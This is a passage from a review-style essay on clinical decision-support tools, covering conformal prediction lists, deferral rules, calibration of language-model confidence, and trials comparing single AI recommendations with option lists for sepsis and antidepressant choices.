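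A small calibration set makes the figure even less dependable. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images many times, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations covered less than 85% of new images. With 200, none did. Average coverage was above 90% in both cases, but a hospital that calibrates its tool only once could get coverage well below that average.

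Setting a reliable limit on rare, dangerous errors takes far more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested whether the evidence could support a limit on the rate of severe errors in three medical imaging tasks. The evidence supported a 5% limit in two tasks and a 1% limit in none, because there were too few severe cases to support 1% even if the method had made no errors. As a rough rule, n cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 3/n, so a 1% limit needs about 300 severe cases with no errors.

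A list can also meet the guarantee without being useful. A model that guessed at random would meet it by listing nearly everything. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that the method reached its target in every setting, but the lists were informative only when the model was accurate. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists with labels from several experts. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

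The simplest form of the method can produce an empty list. If eight drugs each have a probability of 12.5%, none reaches the 15% threshold, so the doctor sees no options when the model's predictions are very uncertain. Another version avoids this by adding options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a calibrated total.

When a list has several options, the practitioner still has to choose between them, and Hullman and colleagues note that a conformal set does not show how credible each one is. Sometimes such a list is best read as a reason to find out more. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* applies the conformal method to predicting whether a lung cancer will respond to treatment. If the set contains both "yes" and "no", the tests have not settled the question, and the paper recommends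 closer monitoring or further tests for that patient, not a change of treatment.

### When the tool withholds its advice

A list of every option gives almost no advice, and some tools are designed to defer in such cases, meaning they give none. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* bases this decision on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is lowest when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the tool gives its prediction. Otherwise, the clinician decides without a prediction from the tool.

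A probability threshold that works for one task may not work for another. Madrid-García and colleagues kept only answers with a probability of at least 90%. This threshold kept about three-quarters of Jev's exam answers, and 98.5% of those were right. On the 52 diagnostic cases, it kept 13 of Jev's answers, of which 11 were right. It kept 23 of GPT-6 Sol's answers on the same cases, all correct, but withheld another 17 that were also correct.

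Whether a tool should defer to a person depends on that person's accuracy as well as the tool's uncertainty. If a tool is right in 60% of unclear cases and the doctor in 50%, deferring to the doctor would mean ten fewer correct decisions per hundred of these cases. But if the tool is right 90% of the time and a specialist 97%, the tool should defer even when its uncertainty is low. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes earlier work on a system tuned to one expert, which defers when that expert is likely to be more accurate. To build such a system, developers would need many of the expert's past decisions together with the right answers. In child protection they seldom have the right answers, because nobody knows whether a family that a social worker did not visit needed a visit.

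Sometimes the tool should request more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models the same 200 sets of clinical facts and let them make a diagnosis, request more information or defer to a clinician. The models' choices differed in 137 of the 200 sets. In one model, the extra information more clearly affected whether it then made a diagnosis than whether the diagnosis was right.

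Missing information does not always affect a recommendation. If a guideline recommends treatment at three or more points and the patient already has three, a missing test that could only add points cannot change the recommendation, but it could if she had two. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) found that language models tended to adjust how often they abstained overall, without reliably identifying which cases they could decide. In 82% of the errors analysed, a model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and reached a firm conclusion.

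### Evidence for and against each option

All these methods begin with the model's assessment of the options. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, suggested starting with the practitioner's own ideas instead. In his "evaluative AI", the practitioner picks an option she is considering, and the tool shows her the evidence for and against it. The tool may also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any.

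Developers can measure the weight of a piece of evidence by comparing how common it is with and without a diagnosis. Imagine that 60% of melanomas have an irregular border but only 20% of harmless moles do. An irregular border is three times as common in melanoma, so it counts in favour of that diagnosis. If 10% of melanomas and 50% of harmless moles are an even colour, an even colour is one-fifth as common in melanoma and counts against it. On a logarithmic scale, the two weights are +1.1 and −1.6. Their sum is −0.5, so a mole with both features is slightly less likely than average to be a melanoma. (Adding the weights assumes that border and colour are unrelated among melanomas and among harmless moles.)

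*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. This layout lets a doctor reject one piece of evidence and keep the rest. If she sees that poor lighting has hidden the variation in a mole's colour, she can ignore the −1.6 for colour and take the irregular border more seriously. A single risk score would not let her do that. In social care, a caseworker who knows that three earlier reports came from an angry ex-partner could discount them in the same way.

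In experiments by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), reported in *Towards the New XAI*, participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system when it gave them weighted evidence than when it gave a recommendation, although they were slightly more likely to rely on the system too little. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation. The approach is better suited to a doctor with time to compare diagnoses than to a call screener with a queue.

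*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to treatments in a sepsis prototype. When the doctor selects a plan, the screen shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan, and how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients. Twenty-five physicians tried this and other designs. The predicted risks for different plans are still open to confounding by indication.

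### How sure is a language model?

A doctor can also ask a language model for a list of treatments and its confidence in each. Researchers often check these confidence levels with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right (90%), and 40 answers at 80% confidence, of which 28 are right (70%). The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 7 points.

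Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions to each of six models. The calibration error, or gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Averaged across the models, the error was lowest for questions about skin (4.1 points) and highest for "Social and Preventive Medicine" (14.1 points), where the models were also least accurate. This is a reason for caution in social care, although the researchers did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions.

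Newer models can do better than those. On the rheumatology exam, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 98.8% and its accuracy was 99.4%. On the diagnostic cases, its average confidence was 81% and its accuracy was 77%, which is still fairly close. But Jev, which was well calibrated on the exam, had an average confidence of 66% on the cases and got only half of them right. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore little reason to trust the same model's confidence about patients.

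Smaller models, which a hospital could run on its own computers to protect patients' data, have often done worse. The two models in the Arabic and English study were strongly overconfident. Adjusting a single number, the "temperature", removed most of the error in their confidence. But a model that was 70% confident in every answer and got 70% right would be perfectly calibrated without helping the doctor decide which answers to check. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found a similar problem in two small models that answered questions about medical images. On the hardest set of questions, their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

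*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompting strategies, and none consistently improved calibration. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers worked better overall but required more computing. A tool can also use these counts to build a conformal list, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains. Each answer's score is 1 minus the share of runs in which the model chose it. If the model chooses B in 18 of 20 runs and A and C once each, B scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and A and C each score 0.95.

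Another method uses the probabilities a model calculates for each piece of text it generates. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these were better calibrated than the confidence the models expressed in words. All these methods measure how firmly a model favours an answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will still appear confident.

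### Options that never reach the list

Even well-calibrated confidence in the listed options is of little use if the right one is missing. If the probabilities must add up to 100% across the list, none is left for an option outside it. Madrid-García and colleagues also gave their models 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one of their answers a probability of 90% or more. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

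A language model that writes its own list can consider a wider range of options, but it may leave out something important. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, concludes that omissions are more common than false statements and more dangerous to patients. One study it cites found that models covered administrative points well but frequently left out urgent steps, such as sending a patient for emergency care. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) found that models' treatment plans gave too little space to non-drug treatments, including surgery.

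The options a model lists can depend on who asks. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers included it, so most of the models could name the drug but left it out when asked the general question. Part of the gap between clinicians and patients may arise because the clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis, while most of the patients' versions only described symptoms.

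Asking for more options also brings in worse ones. The researchers had 29 of the models rate treatments as first choices on a scale from −3 to +3. Of the 777 options that the models commonly recommended when asked about a particular type of treatment, 136 had an average rating below zero, compared with 8 of 239 when the question was open-ended. The models usually attached conditions to the poorer options. In 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models reserved it for patients whom other treatments had not helped. A tool that turned these answers into a bare list would drop that condition and put brain surgery next to a first-line drug. Because experts disagree about many of these treatments, the audit had no answer key, so it measures how the lists vary and not whether they are complete.

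Tools trained on records have a stricter limit. Qin and colleagues restrict their cancer tool to treatments that doctors have given often enough to similar patients. This sensible safeguard also keeps new drugs off the list. In social care, the best help for a family might be to pay off its rent arrears or arrange for a grandmother to move in. If the agency has never recorded such help, a model trained on its files cannot propose it or estimate its effect, and nothing on the screen will show that it is missing. A blank line where the practitioner can enter her own option would at least record what the list left out.

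## Do practitioners choose better from several options than from one recommendation?

A well-known experiment suggested that a longer list of options can make doctors choose worse, even if the list includes the best one. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, asked family doctors about a patient with osteoarthritis who was due to see a surgeon. Some doctors could either keep the plan as it was or also start a painkiller, and 72% started it. Others could start either of two painkillers or neither, and only 53% started one.

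In Redelmeier and Shafir's experiment, the share of doctors who prescribed no drug rose from 28% to 47% when a second drug was available. If doctors had fixed preferences, adding a drug could only lower that share or leave it unchanged, because anyone who preferred the first drug to none would still start one of the two. The researchers concluded that some doctors found it hard to decide between the drugs and so started neither. They saw similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons considering surgery on the carotid artery, and among legislators considering hospital closures.

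If doctors generally behave this way, software should show them as few options as possible. But Roswarski and Murray could not reproduce the result in 2006. Their participants were academic physicians, and the title of their paper suggests that supervising students may protect these doctors from the bias. The original experiment still remained influential, and Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations of it.

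### Choosing between similar painkillers

Collins had just helped to run a new trial, reported in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025). It gave 402 American primary care doctors two cases each. One was an updated version of the 1995 case, in which a patient with hip osteoarthritis was due to see a surgeon and the doctor could also start a new anti-inflammatory drug. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for three more days of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw one alternative in each case. The rest saw two drugs for the hip patient and two, three or four for the patient with back pain.

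| Share of doctors who chose an alternative | One shown | Two or more shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain: add an anti-inflammatory drug to the referral | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain: replace the opioid with an anti-inflammatory drug | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

More alternatives made doctors more likely to leave the existing plan, the opposite of the 1995 result. (Altinger and colleagues say that 47% of the doctors in 1995 chose an alternative when they saw one and 28% when they saw two. They appear to have mixed up these figures with the shares who prescribed nothing.)

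Random clicking does not explain the results of the back pain case well. Doctors who clicked at random would choose an alternative 50% of the time when the screen showed the existing plan and one alternative, 67% of the time with two alternatives and 80% with four. In the trial, 55% of doctors chose an alternative when shown two, 59% when shown three and 55% when shown four. Each of these groups had only 67 or 68 doctors, so the trial could have missed a real difference of 15 points between two alternatives and four.

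The groups also differed more than random assignment usually produces. Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of the other doctors, and the analysis did not adjust for this. The imbalance would matter only if men and women tend to answer such cases differently.

The trial did not involve AI, and it measured whether doctors changed the existing plan, not whether they chose correctly. Altinger and colleagues wrote the cases so that a reasonable doctor could keep the plan or change it, and they told doctors to assume that there was no single right answer. The alternatives were nearly interchangeable, because all were anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits, picked at random from a longer list, and doctors were told to assume equal costs. A doctor could therefore simplify the task by deciding whether to use an anti-inflammatory drug at all, since it hardly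 mattered which one she picked.

Doctors may also read a list of several similar drugs on a screen as a recommendation for that type of drug. In an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, cited by Altinger and colleagues, doctors chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the screen grouped those treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own. The designer of an option list can therefore influence the choice without ranking the options. A child protection screen might similarly push screeners towards support if it listed three kinds of family support separately but had only one entry for investigation, though this is a guess.

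### An experiment with harder choices

Treatments for sepsis differ far more than two painkillers do. They include fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, and diuretics, which remove fluid, and the wrong choice can harm the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues tested an AI system on decisions like these, first on old records and then with physicians.

The system finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's current state and groups them by which of twelve treatment plans doctors chose. It recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. Each plan has about eight cases on average, so one death more or less can change its death rate by about 12 percentage points. Confounding by indication is also a risk. One of the study's sample screens recommends stopping fluids and reducing the blood pressure drugs, which doctors tend to do when a patient is already recovering, so the plan's low death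 rate may not be due to the treatment.

On weighted importance sampling, the system scored higher than the doctors overall, but not in complex cases, defined as those where the reasonable treatments differed widely. It also scored lower than the doctors under two of the researchers' three other definitions of a complex case.

| Patients | Estimated value of the system's choices, compared with the doctors' |
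|---|---|
| All 6,928 patients | +2.97 |
| Severe organ failure | +2.37 |
| Reasonable treatments that differ widely | −1.43 |
| Many reasonable treatments | −1.70 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 |

Only the figure for all patients is clearly different from zero. But the drop relative to simpler cases was statistically significant both for patients with many abnormal results and for those with widely differing treatments. The system did about as well with the sickest patients as with patients in general, so severity alone does not explain the drop. It was least reliable when the right treatment was unclear, which is when a doctor would most want advice.

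In late 2025 the team gave six such cases, based on real patients, to American critical care physicians. The analysis included 228 of them, most from academic hospitals. Each physician completed at least four cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours in each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. One showed a single recommendation, another showed two or three "options to consider", and the last showed one to three "options to avoid", which were the plans with the highest death rates. Each physician saw no advice for one randomly chosen case.

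Five sepsis experts had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output. The researchers called the top-rated plans in each case optimal. The experts were not always confident. In some cases the best plan scored only 5, and up to four plans could tie for the top score.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
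|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | not applicable |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the list of options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). Physicians did about as well with the option list as with no advice. The researchers had expected less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice, but the experiment provided no evidence that they did.

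Even the one significant result is weaker under the analysis that Sivaraman and colleagues registered. They had planned to compare the full 1-to-7 ratings, but the main paper compares the share of optimal choices, which they considered easier to interpret. On the full ratings, the single recommendation still led to better choices than the options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Compared with no advice, the single recommendation multiplied the odds of a higher-rated choice by an estimated 1.22 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.67), so it may not have helped at all.

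### How physicians improved on bad advice

Physicians given a single recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, although the recommended plan was optimal only about a third of the time. Many of them chose a plan close to the recommended one but not identical, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation".

One of the cases was Margaret Kim (a pseudonym), aged 63, whose blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid for a kidney infection. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those who saw no advice to make a blood pressure drug conditional on her response to more fluid. The system could not have recommended this plan, because none of its twelve options was conditional.

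To measure adaptation, the researchers placed the plans on a grid with fluid decisions along one side and blood pressure drugs along the other. An "adjacent" plan matched the recommendation on one treatment and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose adjacent plans less often than they did without advice (21% against 49%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (39% against 26%), though this increase could be due to chance. They also chose the recommended plan itself more often than they did without advice (27% against 8%). The size of this increase did not clearly depend on whether the advice was good.

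Sivaraman and colleagues infer that a surprising recommendation made physicians look at the patient again and find a better plan nearby. Some of the physicians' comments support this, though only seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case. Five of these seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

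The same figures could arise if physicians moved towards any recommendation, good or bad. Suppose half of those who see a recommendation move one step closer to it without judging its quality. In a case with good advice, 20 of 100 physicians would have chosen the recommended plan anyway, 50 an adjacent plan and 30 a plan two steps away. After seeing the recommendation, 25 move from an adjacent plan to the recommended one and 15 move from two steps away to an adjacent plan, so the number choosing an adjacent plan falls from 50 to 40. In a case with poor advice, nobody would have chosen the recommended plan, 24 would have chosen an adjacent plan and 76 a plan two steps away. This time 12 move to the recommended plan and 38 move to an adjacent one, so the number choosing an adjacent plan rises from 24 to 50.

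Moving towards a poor recommendation helped in this experiment because the best plan was often next to it. When the advice was poor, the odds that an adjacent plan was optimal were 48 times the odds for a more distant plan. In other cases the best plan might be at the opposite corner of the grid, and physicians who compromised with the AI would do worse. Six cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data.

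The option list produced less adaptation and more confusion. Its two or three plans sometimes conflicted, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Six participants made similar comments, five of whom had seen the options to consider. Among those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would prefer to know what to do. When physicians were mistakenly warned against a high-quality plan, only 4% chose it, compared with 16% of physicians without advice.

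Physicians rated the three formats about equally easy to use, but their decisions differed depending on the format. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors which one they liked would have missed that difference.

### When a list helps

The painkiller and sepsis results are compatible because in both experiments, doctors who saw a list chose from it more often. In the sepsis experiment, the share of physicians who picked a listed plan rose from 16% without advice to 39% with the options to consider. By the measure that Altinger and colleagues used, the sepsis list was a success. But when its plans were poor, the share who picked one still rose, from 2% to 18%. Choosing from the list was an improvement in the painkiller trial only because every drug on it was acceptable.

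A little arithmetic shows when a list should be more useful than a single recommendation. Let a be the share of cases in which the top recommendation is right, c the share in which the list contains the right option, and s the share of those cases in which the doctor picks it. If she always follows the advice, the list does better when

c × s > a

Suppose the top recommendation is right in 50% of cases and a list of three contains the right option in 80%. A doctor who picks correctly 70% of the time when the right option is listed will be right in 56% of cases, so the list is better for her. If she picks correctly only 60% of the time, she will be right in 48% of cases and would do better with the single recommendation. The list is better only if she picks correctly more than 62.5% of the time (50 ÷ 80) when the right option is listed.

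When the options are interchangeable painkillers, the list almost always contains a good option and practitioners almost always pick one, because none of the options is bad. In the sepsis cases, physicians who always chose from the list would have been right in about 31% of cases, no better than if they had always taken the single recommendation. The longer list contained more good plans but also more bad ones, and physicians could not reliably tell which were good.

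The formula does not account for the practitioner's freedom to reject the whole list or for the patient's preferences. A list that lets the patient follow her preferences can help her even if the practitioner's accuracy does not change.

People do better with lists when they can recognise the right answer on sight. Researchers have tested conformal lists mostly on tasks such as labelling pictures. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) also compared conformal lists with the model's top answer alone. The lists were no better on easy pictures, and sometimes worse. They helped more with pictures unlike those the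 model was trained on, especially when the lists were short.

Lists of options helped people with hard pictures but didn't help doctors with hard cases of sepsis. One likely reason is that people can check the word "colander" against a blurry photograph, while a doctor can't immediately check the suggestion "stop fluids" because its effects may take hours to appear.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

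Designers can also change when the advice appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who had to swap ingredients to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these "cognitive forcing" designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

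Deciding before seeing the AI's advice could also stop a doctor from learning from good advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that recommendations may fail to influence experts who have already formed a judgment. In the sepsis experiment, physicians with a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that the AI had given them an initial plan, and more likely to say that it had made them second-guess their own. Physicians who had to decide first would get no initial plan from the AI, but it could still make them reconsider. Two participants wanted to see the options to avoid only after making a first decision.

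The right timing may depend on what the doctor is trying to do. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the researchers also visited six intensive care teams and asked physicians to think aloud while trying their designs. The physicians used different kinds of information to resolve contradictions in the patient's results, consider alternatives or settle on a plan. They valued information that was new to them and suited the decision they were making. Such interviews are a good way to find out what doctors want from a tool, and these had encouraged the team to think that less prescriptive help would be better. The later experiment shows why designers also need to measure the decisions doctors make.

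### Do patients with depression do better?

A doctor choosing an antidepressant has hours or weeks to decide, and her patient's preferences matter, so option lists should suit this task better than treating sepsis. Early results with imperfect advice were still discouraging. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with a panel of experts. Wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation made their choices worse.

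Two later trials followed real patients. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested a tool made by Aifred Health. It estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations, and ranks them by that chance. Below or beside these, it lists other treatments from the Canadian guidelines for which it has no estimate. The tool also tracks symptoms and, at each visit, suggests next steps from the guidelines.

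The researchers randomly assigned clinicians in Canada and the United States to work with or without the tool. Both groups got the same training in the guidelines and the same symptom questionnaires from their patients. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (29%) in the tool group were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the other group (p = 0.01). Symptom scores also fell faster with the tool, by 1.26 points a week compared with 0.37.

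The difference is large and matters to patients, but the evidence is fragile. The trial ended early because its money ran out. The researchers would have expected about 10% of the comparison patients to recover, or roughly two of the 19. If the true rate was 10%, the chance that none of the 19 would recover was about 14% (0.9^19). If two of them had recovered, the same statistical test would have given p = 0.19, which is not significant.

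The two groups of clinicians may also have differed. Those with the tool recruited far more patients, perhaps because they were more enthusiastic, and enthusiasm could have improved their care in other ways. Neither the patients nor the people who rated their symptoms knew which group the patients were in, which makes wishful reporting less likely. Many of the researchers worked for Aifred Health or owned shares in it.

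If the tool works, better follow-up could account for the whole improvement, rather than the ranked list. Clinicians opened the AI's results at only about two-thirds of first treatment visits and almost never afterwards, as the designers intended, but they kept using the guideline suggestions. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first for most patients, so its top choice was not very tailored to the individual.

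PETRUSHKA, which shows a doctor and patient three antidepressants, has the stronger evidence. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 540 patients at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Within eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped the drug they were first prescribed, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. For every ten or so patients who used the tool, one more stayed on the drug than in usual care. Fewer patients stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%), so patients using the tool were not just putting up with unpleasant drugs for longer.

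It is less clear that patients who used the tool felt better. At eight weeks, the two groups reported similar symptoms. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group reported milder depression, with an average PHQ-9 score of 7.1 compared with 9.2 in usual care. But these averages come from only 129 patients in each group, less than half of those who entered the trial. The patients also knew whether they had used the tool, and people who believe their drug suits them may rate their mood more favourably. Assessors who did not know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026).

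The benefit seemed to be limited to primary care. *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that 16% of PETRUSHKA patients and 28% of usual-care patients in primary care stopped their first drug, while patients of psychiatrists showed no significant difference. The researchers and Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, plausibly suggest that psychiatrists already know enough about the drugs to choose well without the tool. But subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients of psychiatrists, far too few to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Five of 15 stopped their first drug with the tool, and three of 18 without it.

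Cipriani went further in an interview for HCPLive, *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), saying that for doctors without psychiatric training, using the tool is much better than relying on clinical judgment. The trial supports this claim for keeping patients on a drug, but it did not test the tool against a doctor's judgment, because doctors who used PETRUSHKA still chose the drug with their patients.

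The tool also changed which drugs people took. In the PETRUSHKA group, 81% of patients got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while doctors in usual care prescribed sertraline to about half of theirs. Patients may have persisted because PETRUSHKA matched each of them to the right drug, because those three drugs are easier to keep taking than sertraline, or because the patients had helped to choose. If the three drugs are just easier to keep taking, a one-line guideline could have achieved much the same.

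A trial with more groups could separate these explanations. PETRUSHKA already ranks its three drugs, so researchers could show some doctors all three and others only the top one. A third group could get a fixed recommendation that ignores the patient's details. If patients did equally well when doctors saw only the top drug, the list would not have improved their health, though some patients might still prefer to have a choice.

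## Do clinicians working with AI decide better than either alone?

The sepsis experiment allowed a comparison of physicians alone, the system alone, and the two together, which trials of decision support often leave out. Physicians alone did better than the system alone, and physicians who saw its single recommendation did better still. The gain over unaided physicians could have been due to chance, but it would be evidence of complementarity if a larger experiment confirmed it. The PETRUSHKA trial has no figure for the software alone, so it cannot show whether doctors and patients improved on the software's ranking or made it worse.

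If L stands for the average error, joint decisions show complementarity when

L(joint) < min(L(person), L(system))

where "min" means the smaller of the two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that the pair can settle on an answer that neither of them first proposed.

Many trials test only whether clinicians decide better with AI than without it. When the AI is good, this is much easier to achieve than deciding better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases and the software in 90. If she tosses a coin in each case to decide whether to copy the software, she will be right in about 75. A trial would show a gain of about 15 percentage points, although about 15 more patients would have got the right decision if she had copied the software every time.

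### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly predate today's language models. To combine different measures, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

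| Joint decisions compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of person and system | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the system was stronger | −0.54 |

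People usually did better with the system than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The exception was when the person alone did better than the system alone, as the physicians did in the sepsis experiment. Explanations and displays of the system's confidence, which many designers had relied on, made no significant difference.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the pair, because chance partly determines which one looks better. If a doctor, a program and the pair are all right 70% of the time, a small experiment might record 68% for the doctor, 72% for the program and 70% for the pair, so the pair would appear two points worse than the program. This effect shrinks in larger experiments and is unlikely to explain a g of −0.54.

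A newer synthesis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations were also associated with larger gains over the person alone.

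AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for this synthesis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its conclusions about what helps are exploratory, since experiments that split up the work may differ from the rest in other ways. But its main pattern matches that of the 2024 review, which was compiled by hand from almost entirely different studies.

### Trials with language models

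Three trials tested how well American doctors reasoned about written cases with and without versions of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The scores below are shares of the points on a marking scheme, not shares of correct diagnoses. The first row gives medians and the others give means.

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
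| Management, 92 physicians | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Diagnosis with a customised model, 70 physicians | 75% | 85% (model first) or 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

In the earliest study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Half could use ChatGPT alongside their usual resources. They scored two points higher than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% interval 2 to 30).

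The researchers suggest that physicians may not have known how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt for the model-only test, while the physicians had to write theirs. The trial did not test this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that other proposed explanations, such as doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression, are also untested. It adds that the interval includes a modest benefit, so the trial did not show that the model makes no difference.

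The management trial tested decisions about what to do next, for example when a lung scan happens to show a shadow. The right decision depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for a follow-up and how she feels about an invasive test. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so adding a physician to the model had no measurable benefit.

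The marking scheme may have inflated the gain, because it gave points for every reasonable answer and took none away for wrong ones. A doctor who copied six suggestions from the model, four sensible and two harmful, would outscore a colleague who wrote down three sensible ones. In a clinic, the two harmful suggestions could matter more than the extra sensible one.

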